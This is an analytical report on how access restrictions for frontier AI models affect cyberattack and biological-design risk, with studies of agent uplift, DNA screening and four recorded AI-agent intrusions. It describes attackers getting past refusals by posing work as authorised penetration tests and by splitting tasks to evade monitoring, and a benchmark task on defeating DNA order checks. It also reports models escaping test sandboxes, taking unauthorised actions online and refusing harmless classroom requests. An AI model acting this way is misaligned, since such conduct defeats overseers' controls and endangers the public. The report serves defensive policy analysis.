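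**net head start = time until similar capability spreads − (time to find + time to fix + time to install)**

By a rough estimate, open-weight models took at most seven months to match Mythos Preview. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and AISI found that the model matched Mythos Preview's successor in simulated attacks.

Suppose defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, 45 to fix it and 60 to install the repair. They finish in 135 days, 75 days before the 210 days are up. A hospital that takes 200 days to install the same repair finishes 65 days too late. All the inputs in this example except the 210 days are invented.

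An average can also hide a large number of late repairs. If defenders complete the same fraction of the remaining repairs each day, then

**share of flaws still open = e^(−head start ÷ average repair time)**

With a head start of 210 days and an average repair time of 135 days, about 21% of flaws are still open when the capability spreads. If there were 10,000 flaws, roughly 2,100 would still be open, and an attacker may need only one of them.

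Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the eight weeks to early June, an average of about 200 each. Anthropic then invited about 150 more organisations to join.

This is strong evidence that defenders could use the model to find flaws, but weaker evidence of uplift, because the partners might have found some of those flaws with older tools. The total also counts flaws found rather than repairs installed, and the defenders' head start depends on the repairs.

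Fixing flaws may well be slower than finding them. Volunteers maintain many widely used open-source programs, and a list of 200 urgent flaws could overwhelm them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for open-source security, partly to pay for patching and automating it.

### When the repair reveals the flaw

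Once a repair is public, attackers don't need a model as good as the defenders' to find the same flaw, because they can compare the old code with the new and work backwards from what changed. The head-start calculation assumes that they do need one.

GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox in Epoch AI's October 2026 report, for about $1,000 per exploit. Firefox is open-source, so its developers can publish a code change before users receive the version that contains it. Anthropic found that Mythos, a strong closed model, needed only 31 minutes to write an exploit for a publicly known flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

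After publication, the relevant sum is therefore

**exposure = time until the user installs the repair − time to build an exploit**

If a user takes 60 days to install a patch and an attacker takes one day to exploit the flaw it fixes, the user is exposed for 59 days, however early defenders found the flaw.

A published repair can leave users who are slow to install it worse off, because it gives anyone with an open-weight model a good idea of where to look for the flaw. Without the repair, an attacker would have to discover the flaw independently, which may never happen. If Glasswing leads to thousands of published repairs, a criminal group could spend $100,000 on exploits for 100 of the repaired flaws and choose the most useful.

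The case for giving defenders access first is strongest for browsers, cloud services and other software that a company can update itself within hours or days, and weakest for hospital equipment and industrial controllers, which may wait months for an update. Software developers can shorten the time between a security fix becoming public and users installing it by keeping the fix out of public code until the new version is ready.

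Epoch AI's result also comes from one program. A working exploit for a browser flaw does not always give an attacker control of the computer, because browsers isolate web pages from the rest of the machine. The attacker may need a second flaw to escape that isolation.

### Objections to restricted access

Restricting a model can help if defenders use the delay, and each new model can provide another one, though some critics doubt that this achieves much when open-weight models catch up within months. The benefit of restricting any particular model expires once attackers can download something equally capable, because blocks on the older closed model then mostly hinder defenders. Anthropic has already loosened some of its rules, and Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards interrupt Claude Code sessions about 60% less often than Fable 5's did.

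Vetted users can also leak access or lose control of it. If 200 organisations each have a 1% chance per year of an intruder taking over an approved account, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one takeover in a year is 87%. An agent makes such an account more valuable, because the intruder needs less skill to use it.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. The thieves who used a stolen Anthropic API key for about three weeks could have used it for at most one week if it had expired after seven days. Anthropic can also close a compromised account. All these controls would be useless against an intruder who stole the weights of Mythos.

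The objection about fairness is harder to answer. Axios notes that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. At launch, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists other grounds for caution, including that a government could compel a customer to hand over access, or that a customer mainly serves the military, intelligence agencies or police.

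Small firms may struggle with the evidence requirements too. The hospital's contractor cannot get Red Team Access as an individual. A small testing firm without an accreditation, a recent CVE credit or similar proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work. These requirements could exclude a competent person working alone but admit a large firm with one careless employee.

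Anthropic's answer is partly to widen the lowest tier, which individuals can join on a paid plan, and partly to share the model's output without giving customers direct access to it. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but the customer cannot tell Mythos to write an exploit. Small organisations also benefit when Microsoft or Apple repairs software they use, though this does not fix flaws in a hospital's custom programs.

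Anthropic considers output-only products much less risky than direct access, probably rightly, but Epoch AI's experiment suggests a way around the restriction. If an attacker could pass off somebody else's open-source code as their own, Claude Security would find the flaw and supply a fix, and an open-weight model might then write the exploit. Protection therefore depends on checking who owns the code as well as on withholding direct access to the model.

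### Models that stay inside the company

Internal-only access is the narrowest level. A developer may keep a model internal during testing, or indefinitely if it judges the model too dangerous to release. This prevents most misuse by outsiders but also gives outside defenders no head start. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the Glasswing partners could not have used it to find flaws while other developers caught up.

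Internal models can also give their developer research uplift that outsiders lack. AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, including for building the next model. In METR's pilot, people with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast on one programming task as people with an older model. If all of a company's research sped up equally, and its staff had such a model three months before everyone else, they would do 5.4 months of work in that time.

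Most research would not. If a model makes a share f of the work s times as fast, then

**overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − f) + f ÷ s]**

If only half the work speeds up by a factor of 1.8, the overall speed-up is 1.29, and three months produce about 3.9 months of work. A company that always had the better model would gain about 3.4 months a year over its rivals. This modest lead would grow if the extra research further improved the next internal model.

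Anthropic's work on protein design shows why the size of this advantage depends on the baseline. The company used Mythos 5.1 to design proteins that bind to chosen targets, and nearly 50% of the designs worked in laboratory tests across 12 targets, compared with a usual rate of 10–15%. Outside biologists could use Mythos for such work only through the access programme, which makes the advantage look large. But on a later test of the same skill, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, between Mythos 5.1 at 79.1% and Mythos 5.2 at 85.1%. Researchers who can use Opus for this work may lose very little by not having Mythos.

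Outsiders have trouble measuring any such advantage when a model stays internal. Customers can test a public model against its developer's claims, but an internal model gets outside scrutiny only if the developer invites it or a law requires it. Limiting access also does not limit what an agent itself does. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the newest Mythos broke out of its closed test environments less often, but vetting the user would not have stopped the remaining escapes.

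## Biological tools and laboratories

An agent can carry out a cyberattack entirely by sending text to computers. A biology project can start the same way, but eventually somebody has to buy materials, run equipment and keep cells alive. For example, Anthropic used Mythos 5.1 to design protein sequences, but a laboratory had to make the proteins and test them.

Feedback is also slower than in hacking. A protein designer may wait days for a laboratory result, and every failed design uses materials and staff time. Software can rank designs beforehand, but its rankings are only predictions. Suppose one in ten of an agent's designs works. A laboratory that makes 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one that works. Someone without a laboratory can't find out which of the 20 designs work.

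### From a question to a laboratory result

A common teaching experiment makes bacteria glow green by giving them the gene for a fluorescent protein. Like most projects that involve designing DNA, it goes through the stages below.

| Stage | What agents have done in tests | What the agent still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and planning | Answered hard written questions, sometimes better than experts | A user who can tell good answers from bad |
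| Choosing a design tool | Usually picked a suitable one when the question was plain | A clear description of the goal |
| Running the tool | Often succeeded, with slips that spoiled some attempts | Access to the tool and enough computing power |
| Planning the DNA | Produced designs that passed expert review | Little, in simple cases |
| Obtaining the DNA | Prepared designs for a machine that makes DNA | A supplier or a machine, and money |
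| Laboratory work | Wrote instructions for people and programs for robots | Materials, equipment, and skilled hands or a suitable robot |
| Checking the result | Used measurements to plan the next experiment | Somebody, or a robot, to take the measurements |

Agents do best in the upper rows of the table. Only about 6% of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues finished the core laboratory tasks, with or without a chatbot, so help with the computer work alone may not be much use to a beginner. It may be more useful to a trained biologist with a laboratory, who already has the equipment and manual skill and may lack only the programming.

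*AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity*, a position paper, similarly argues that agents are good at planning and at working with software and robots, but still struggle with hands-on work and unexpected physical problems. Its near-term concern is therefore more with groups that can pair an agent with automated equipment, especially well-funded ones, than with lone beginners.

### Choosing and running biological tools

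Biological design tools are specialised programs that predict or design proteins, genes and other biological sequences. Many have no simple interface. Users have to find the right tool, format their data, choose settings and interpret error messages. This work has kept many biologists from using the tools, but an AI agent might do it for them.

*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test by RAND. The test covered seven models: Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6.

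The first part had 61 questions about which tool suits a task. Agents could search the web, and they answered each question three times with a list of 53 tools and three times without it. On the 32 questions that described only a function, such as designing a protein, six of the seven models scored above 80% with the list and slightly lower without it. On the other 29, which described a particular project with some potential for harm, many scores were between 30% and 70%.

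Refusals explain part of that drop, but models that answered nearly every question also did worse. The researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the second set may just have been harder. Agents can clearly help someone who knows what function they need, but it is less clear from the test whether they can help someone who has only a goal.

In the second part, agents had to operate two tools that an earlier risk index had marked as high priority. One predicts how mutations affect a virus's ability to escape antibodies, and the agents had to reproduce results its developers had published. The other designs new proteins, and the agents had to show they could use it on green fluorescent protein and on a viral protein. Each agent had ten attempts at each version of a task.

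Agents that attempted the tasks could usually complete them, but few did so every time. Many failures came from a single mistake in otherwise sensible work. Grok 4.3, for example, often abandoned the protein-design tool because the computer had no graphics processor, although the agent's instructions said the resources provided were enough. A user could have corrected this in one message, even without knowing the tool. Lee and colleagues therefore think their tests of agents working alone may underestimate what a person and an agent can do together.

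The researchers also varied how much biology the instructions contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. Extra detail helped with the fluorescent protein but not reliably elsewhere, because it was often unrelated to the agent's mistake. For this kind of work, routinely checking the agent's output may help more than having a biology degree.

On the fluorescent protein, the open-weight models did about as well as the closed ones, though the task was too basic to reveal a gap in design ability. On the viral proteins, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 refused most requests, or their providers' filters blocked them. Lee and colleagues did not try to get around the refusals, so they do not know how well these would stop a determined user.

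RAND's test cannot measure uplift because no people attempted the tasks without an agent. The researchers also downloaded the tools and installed the supporting software in advance, so the test left out a step that many beginners fail. Nobody made the proteins, so the scores measure only whether agents operated the software properly, not whether the designs would work.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)*, a 2025 benchmark, tested agents on a longer piece of work. They had to look up a protein's structure, plan changes to it, generate variants with one tool and interpret another tool's predictions about them. Three of the six models refused every task. The other three could find information, identify tools and sometimes run them, but were inconsistent at planning and at applying biological information. At that time, agents had reduced a user's need for technical knowledge more than the need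 for scientific judgement.

ABLE predates the models in RAND's test, so its results are probably out of date. *Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) presents a newer benchmark of 76 tasks, including some on antibodies and enzymes, and compares agents with people and with methods that use no language model. The comparison matters because a good design may result more from the specialised tool than from the agent running it.

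### Designing DNA that a laboratory can make

After choosing a protein, a biologist has to turn it into DNA that a machine can produce. RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on this step. The agents used a simulated benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA in the laboratory. They had to design pieces for the gene for a green fluorescent protein and for a segment of an influenza virus.

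According to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study, models older than GPT-5 consistently missed one requirement for joining the pieces, a small error that would have made the DNA useless. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro avoided this error and reliably produced designs that met every criterion, including expert review.

The study also tested the harmless gene in a laboratory. An agent running on o3, one of the older models, designed the DNA, and bacteria that received the finished gene glowed green. The agent's laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. The older models seldom got everything right, but this result shows that one good attempt is enough if a competent person carries it out. The study's laboratory check did not test whether a beginner could have done the bench work.

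Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and GPT-5 refused every request about influenza. But o3 and Opus 4 also refused about half of the requests for the fluorescent protein, which students make in class. The researchers made no serious attempt to get past these refusals, so they warn against treating them as effective protection.

SecureBio, which also worked on the computer-based novice trial, compared agents directly with human experts in *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026). Eight models made ten attempts at each of three tasks: designing pieces of DNA that a supplier could make and a laboratory could join, programming a liquid-handling robot, and defeating the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders.

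The human experts had a doctorate or similar industry experience, plus at least two years of Python programming. They could not use AI. The experts and the agents were both scored from 0 to 100%.

| Task | Average expert score | Result for the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 33% (12 experts) | Best model: 100% |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 20% (9 experts) | Two models: 100% |
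| Defeating order checks | 22% (13 experts) | Weakest of the three tasks; three models refused every attempt |

Liu and colleagues report that all the models beat the median expert, but the scores leave out refused attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score for designing DNA pieces but refused more than half of the samples, so its score is based on fewer answers than the others. The two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused.

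The experts' low scores may partly reflect their working conditions. They spent 175 hours on about 35 submissions, an average of roughly five hours each. Five hours was also the limit for a task, so many may have run out of time. They earned a flat $200 per task, about $40 an hour, which gave them little incentive to get every detail right. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that every task involved programming, where the agents had their clearest advantage.

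Even so, the benchmark is good evidence that an agent can do well-documented computer tasks in place of a biologist who can program. It is weaker evidence about novices, because no novices worked with the agents. SecureBio says that the tasks cover a narrow part of the work and do not establish that AI has made biological weapons easier to develop.

### Robots and cloud laboratories

A robot can replace some of the manual skill that novices lack. Liu and colleagues tested this with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a standard kit for joining harmless DNA. A human assistant told the model where the materials were and sent it photographs of the robot's work surface. The model wrote the robot's program, and the assistant ran it and returned any error messages. All three runs produced the correct DNA.

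The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulated version of the task, where it did not always check its program before submitting it. In the laboratory, the assistant kept passing error messages back to the model until the program ran. Passing on error messages takes no knowledge of biology, but setting up the robot, loading it and handling the finished DNA take some. Three successes in three runs are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%.

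OpenAI has tested GPT-5 with human scientists and with an automated laboratory. In OpenAI's *Accelerating biological research in the wet lab*, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten reactions per round, and human scientists carried them out and reported the results. In another project, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory, an automated facility that customers control over the internet. According to the *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, that project ran 36,000 experiments. At ten reactions per round, the human team would have needed 3,600 rounds to run as many.

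The Ginkgo project aimed to make a fluorescent protein more cheaply. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a cost of $422 per gram, 40% below the $698 that another group had recently published. The two figures come from different laboratories, so the saving may be partly due to Ginkgo's equipment as well as GPT-5. A fairer test would give human scientists the same robots and the same number of experiments.

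A cloud laboratory can run huge numbers of the experiments it was built for, but it can't do much else. Experts interviewed by NTI said that these laboratories mostly automate fixed workflows and lack the flexibility of a human researcher. For now, the laboratories help people who have a narrow, repetitive question and can pay for the experiments.

### Access to the tool as well as the agent

Someone who wants an agent to do design work needs access to both the agent and the tool. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the risk in a similar way, as a product of AI models, biological data and manufacturing together. Restricting one of them may accomplish a lot or very little, depending on what the others contribute alone. The part of the gain that requires both agent and tool is

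**joint gain = P(both) − P(agent only) − P(tool only) + P(neither)**

where each P is the probability that a user completes the task. Suppose a biologist with no programming experience has a 1% chance of finishing a design task with neither, 2% with the tool alone, 3% with the agent alone and 30% with both. The joint gain is 26 percentage points, out of a total uplift of 29. Separate tests would find that the tool adds 1 point and the agent 2, and both would look harmless. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends testing them in combination for this reason.

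In this example, the tool could have been free to download for years without helping the biologist. When a capable agent becomes available, the biologist's chance rises from 2% to 30%, although the tool and its terms of access have not changed. Assessments of a biological tool can therefore go out of date when somebody releases a better general-purpose model.

NTI reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have made biological software easier to use than dedicated scientific agents did in mid-2025. They can also help users write new tools. Experts NTI interviewed complained that the models' safeguards often interfere with legitimate work.

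If a company restricts the agent, users may find a substitute. If a weaker open-weight agent gives the same biologist a 20% chance of success, withholding the better one removes only 10 of the 29 points of uplift. This is a realistic concern for basic tool use, where RAND found that open-weight models kept up. The better agent may still make a large difference on harder design work.

The organisations that can refuse a user depend on both kinds of access.

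| | Tool on its owner's servers | Tool free to download |
|---|---|---|
| Agent behind an API | AI provider and tool owner | AI provider |
| Open-weight agent on the user's own machine | Tool owner | Neither |

Many tools are in the right-hand column because academic biologists usually publish their software and data. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on an earlier index of 57 leading tools, of which 13 were rated red (high concern) and 15 amber (needs individual assessment). About half the tools received neither rating, so a rule covering every biological tool would restrict much harmless software.

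Drug companies often keep their best tools to themselves, and a growing number of firms offer design services through a website or an API while keeping the underlying model private. OpenAI restricts both the agent and its connections to scientific tools. Its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, is available only to approved customers, and an accompanying plugin links Codex to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

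Restricting a tool has costs. Steph Guerra, a RAND researcher quoted in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), points out that biological data are open because people use them to make discoveries and save lives. Guerra proposes tiers of access, so that legitimate scientists can still use the data most susceptible to misuse. The restriction may also become less effective over time, since agents could rebuild some of what a restricted tool does. The Frontier Model Forum expects them to get better at reproducing parts of such tools from published research.

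### Controls on tools, DNA orders and laboratories

*Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools* (Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards built into biological software are ineffective against current agents.

An AI provider can add more safeguards to models that run on its own servers. The Frontier Model Forum suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review for high-risk work, and monitoring designed for agents. These measures don't help when someone runs an open-weight agent and an open tool on a private computer.

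DNA suppliers can still check that person's order, whichever model produced the design. If the checks at each stage work independently, then

**share of harmful attempts that get through = (1 − a) × (1 − d)**

where a is the share that the AI provider stops and d is the share that DNA suppliers stop. With invented figures of 80% and 90%, 2% get through. With an open-weight model, a is zero and 10% get through. Raising d from 90% to 98% would bring the figure back to 2%. Better order checks can therefore make up for some of the control that developers lose with an open release, provided they cover everyone who can make or buy DNA.

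In the United States, DNA screening rules do not yet cover everyone. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a new national screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

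The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, the machines in RAND's study. They must refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Otherwise, a laboratory could make its own DNA without any supplier seeing the order.

Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy, although suppliers may choose to screen all customers. Two bipartisan bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap, and major American suppliers have endorsed a market-wide rule. Suppliers that screen carefully now bear costs that less careful competitors avoid.

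Screening in other countries also matters, because customers can order DNA from abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks that American rules could spread without a treaty, since foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States. Suppliers would do so only if the American market were worth more to them than the cost of screening.

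Screening also has to keep up with design tools. Some analysts cited by NTI doubt that comparing orders with known dangerous sequences will be enough, and would also screen for what a sequence is likely to do. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software catches some of the altered sequences that AI can produce, but that developers will have to keep adapting it. NIST plans to test screening systems and suppliers with simulated attacks, which should help show how well they work if Congress funds the plan.

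Laboratories are the last place to intervene before a design becomes a living organism. Like an API provider, the operator of a cloud laboratory can check its customers, keep records and refuse requests. It also knows what materials go into its machines, information that an AI provider lacks. An ordinary private laboratory has no such operator, so controls depend more on its staff and its suppliers of equipment and materials.

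In August, RAND proposed nine measures across these stages, according to Axios. They range from limits on sensitive information and materials to better detection of misuse. RAND also counts public-health preparedness as a deterrent, because an attacker has less to gain from releasing a disease that doctors can quickly identify and treat. Preparedness works whether or not the attacker used AI.

The case for laboratory controls will get stronger if automation improves. The experts NTI interviewed expect closer links between agents and laboratories within 18 months and, within two to five years, systems that design, test and retrain in a continuous loop. Such systems could remove much of the need for bench skills. A novice could then hand over the physical work as well, but only to a laboratory that agreed to do it.

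## What recorded attacks show about each access level

Tests measure what an agent can do when researchers set the task. Reports of real attacks also show which models attackers choose and how much of the work they hand over to them. Four published investigations of hacking are detailed enough to compare.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, and attributes the campaign to the Chinese state. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, traced a lone operator in China who ran an agent on a DeepSeek model. The Israeli security company Dream reconstructed a July 2026 intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko, 2026) describes another intrusion from the same month.

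| Case | Model and where it ran | Agent software | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude, on Anthropic's servers | Claude Code, inside the group's own framework | Chose targets and approved the main steps | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| Lone operator, 2026 | DeepSeek, through DeepSeek's API | Hermes | Gave the agent a task and ran separate attacks by hand | The agent broke into nothing; the manual attacks took data from three organisations |
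| Taiwanese government, 2026 | Unknown | Hermes and OpenClaw | Apparently chose the first targets; accounts differ on the rest | The attackers cracked 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records |
| Thai finance ministry, 2026 | Not stated | Hermes | Let the agent run without approving risky commands | Access to several systems, no evidence of data theft |

### Where the models ran

The lone operator's attacks belong under API access, although DeepSeek also publishes its model weights. The configuration files that Unit 42 recovered show that the agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's official API. DeepSeek could therefore have seen the whole session, though Unit 42 does not say whether the company noticed it.

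The same operator had also set up OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and reached both through a third-party service that made the traffic harder to trace. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some requests. OpenAI had already disabled an account it believes was linked to the campaign. The recovered Claude Code sessions contained only routine checks and one software installation request.

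Unit 42 infers that the American providers' controls probably pushed the operator towards DeepSeek, which was more permissive. If so, those controls diverted the attacker to another company's API rather than to a private copy of a model. Price or familiarity with a Chinese service could also explain the choice.

The access level is less clear in the Taiwan case. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that the hackers used open-source AI models. SecurityBrief Asia describes the models as public, which could include a closed model that anyone can pay to use. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT notes that Dream recovered the structure around the model, but the model itself remains unknown.

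Hermes and OpenClaw, the programs that organised the agents, are open source, but this does not show how the attackers accessed the model. In the DeepSeek case, for example, Hermes ran on a model behind an API. Refusals do not help identify the model either, because both open-weight and closed models refuse some requests, and the attackers got past the refusals by presenting the work as an authorised penetration test.

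None of the four cases is therefore a confirmed attack using a model run on the attacker's own machines. Attackers may rarely self-host, since an API is cheap and needs no special hardware, or they may self-host often and investigators may rarely discover it. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

None of the four involved vetted users or internal-only models either. Other recent incidents involved models under test. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (August 2026)* (2026), from the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that a Meta model connected to the internet and compromised another organisation's systems. It also reports 19 instances in which Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions on the live internet. These incidents are relevant to containing agents, but they are not evidence of uplift unless an attacker was using the model.

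### What "autonomous" means in these reports

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours, from scanning a target to exploring its internal network, and a person worked for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes reviewing it.

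If the low ends of these ranges go together, and the high ends do too, people contributed 3% to 5% of the combined time. That is well below the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them, so the measured degree of autonomy depends partly on what the investigator counts.

The attack depended on people in ways that neither percentage measures. They chose the targets and approved the break-ins, the use of stolen credentials and the final selection of data. They also had to check the results, because Claude sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery. Anthropic considers such errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

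Descriptions of the Taiwan intrusion disagree more sharply. *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent, says experts believe it was the first known fully autonomous attack on government agencies. According to CyberScoop, Dream called it "near-autonomous" and stressed how much work it takes to build and tune such a system. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry describes a hybrid of manual operations and AI agents.

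These accounts may differ partly because they draw on different evidence. Dream worked from the agents' files, which might not show what people did elsewhere, while the ministry investigated an attack on its own government's systems. Cris Thomas, a security researcher quoted by AsiaOne, argues that a capable operator still had to choose the target and set the objective.

The agents nevertheless seem to have done a lot without step-by-step direction. SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026) describes 12 waves of attacks over about four days, with up to eight agents working at once on different targets or techniques. Between waves, the agents looked for new methods suited to the government's systems. They also checked their findings and discarded seven that were false. Catching such errors is a useful skill that Claude often lacked in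 2025, but we can't calculate the agents' error rate without knowing how many they missed.

The agents estimated a 99% chance that a particular route into internal systems would work, and it then worked for 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%. All the accounts passed through the same sign-on system, so the 84 successes are closer to one correct prediction than to 84, although SecureWorld treats them as confirmation of the estimate.

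The lone operator that Unit 42 described gave an agent similar freedom, with much worse results. After receiving its initial task, the agent found 84 systems running a program with a known flaw. Only one appeared vulnerable, and the agent failed to break in. It then surveyed ten families of software and chose another program. From 25,209 systems in China, it sampled about 100, probed about 40 and found three with vulnerable versions, but none had the open form that the attack required.

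Unit 42 considers this a narrow failure, since weaker settings on the targets would have let the agent in. It also says the agent did hundreds of hours of targeting work in minutes. That estimate seems high, because even 200 hours would be five hours for each address the agent probed, and surveying the software is unlikely to account for most of that time.

### Why these cases cannot measure uplift

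Attack reports usually provide no baseline. Anthropic's case has no second group of spies with the same skill and targets but no Claude.

Even the success rate per target could hide the main effect of using Claude. Suppose the group broke into five of its 30 targets with Claude, and that without it the group would have had time to attack only five and would have broken into one. Using Claude would then have lowered the success rate from 20% to 17% but raised the number of successful attacks from one to five.

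The lone operator attacked both by hand and with an autonomous agent, and did better by hand, but the results are hard to compare because the manual attacks used different flaws against different targets. Some of the manual attacks also used a list of hosts that the operator later deleted, so Unit 42 could not count all the failures. The operator may have used AI in the manual attacks too. Codex had been given full access to the folders used for developing exploits, but Unit 42 recovered no conversations showing what it did there.

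Investigators often know little about an attacker's skill, but these four cases suggest considerable skill. Anthropic describes the group in its case as well resourced and professionally coordinated. The operator in Unit 42's case claimed to be a security researcher and ran a service that collected news of software flaws. The intruder in Thailand had custom malware and detailed knowledge of the ministry's internal network. Dream said the Taiwan attackers had a sophisticated framework.

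These cases therefore do not test RAND's suggestion that agents make such attacks possible for novices. Anthropic similarly concludes that less experienced groups may now be able to run large attacks, but the group in its own case was experienced.

Diana Kelley of Noma Security, quoted by SecureWorld, points out that the agents in the Taiwan attacks also used known kinds of flaw, such as weak passwords and exposed services, rather than new exploits. A skilled human team could probably have exploited the same weaknesses. Any uplift from the agents was therefore more likely to be in speed, cost or scale than in reaching systems the attackers could not otherwise have entered.

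### How investigators find misuse

Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign through its own monitoring, even though the attackers had split Claude's tasks into pieces that looked harmless separately. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, so it could not rule out help from other models.

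Investigators found the DeepSeek operator because the agent made a mistake. In response to a command sent through Telegram, it started a file server from the operator's home directory instead of an isolated folder, which exposed the operator's target lists, API keys and session logs. Hunt.io and Diachenko found the Thai operation in a similar way, through three open directories on one server. They could read some of the agent's logs but could not determine how the intruder first got in.

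The government and Dream discovered the Taiwan attack separately. The government detected unusual activity in July, and Dream found an online archive of almost 1,400 files. In an earlier case, Trend Micro used leaked AI conversations to reconstruct attacks on six Mexican government bodies.

Evidence about which model an attacker used can also be very limited. In the ransomware case described in Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, the attacker said during negotiations that they had used frontier models, but they had a reason to exaggerate because they were trying to frighten the victim into paying.

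An attacker who runs a model privately and protects the files may leave only the traces of an ordinary intrusion. Speed and repetition could suggest an agent was involved, but would rarely identify the model or where it ran. Misuse through an API may also go unnoticed, but the provider has records to search.

The number of known cases depends on both discovery and publication:

**recorded cases = attacks × share discovered × share of discoveries published**

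Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks through APIs and 400 with self-hosted models. If investigators discover 40% of the API attacks and 5% of the self-hosted ones, and publish half of what they discover, the record will contain 20 API cases and 10 self-hosted cases. The API would look twice as risky even though attackers used self-hosted models four times as often.

Differences in how providers monitor and report misuse distort the count in the same way. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists 37 actor labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. That total partly reflects Anthropic's monitoring and its willingness to publish. A provider that never looked for misuse, or never reported it, could have none on the public record.

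A count of recorded attacks also gives a failed scan the same weight as a major theft of government data. Using the count to rank access levels by risk would require estimates of how many attacks remain hidden and how much harm each attack causes.

### What would make the reports more useful

Investigators should name the exact model and version where they can, and say whether it ran on the developer's servers, a hosting company's or the attacker's own. An agent's configuration files may contain this information, as they did in Unit 42's case, and publishing it would not reveal how to repeat the attack. If the files do not show this, saying so would discourage readers from treating open-source agent software as proof that the model was open-weight.

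A useful description of the scaffold would cover the type of tools, the number of agents and the actions that required human approval.

Human hours would be more informative than the word "autonomous". Analysts could then estimate

**labour saving = hours a human team would need ÷ hours people spent with the agent**

Suppose a human team would need 400 hours for an intrusion. An operator who spends 40 hours building an agent framework and 10 supervising it needs one-eighth of that time. Reusing the framework against a similar target, with another 10 hours of supervision, takes one-fortieth. A report should therefore list preparation and supervision hours separately. The hours needed without AI would still be an estimate, but readers could examine the assumptions behind it.

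Reports should also include failed attempts, with the number of targets tried and the reasons for failure. Providers can add refused requests and blocked accounts, which outside investigators rarely see. These figures would allow fairer comparisons between agents and reduce the bias towards striking successes, though they would not replace a control group.

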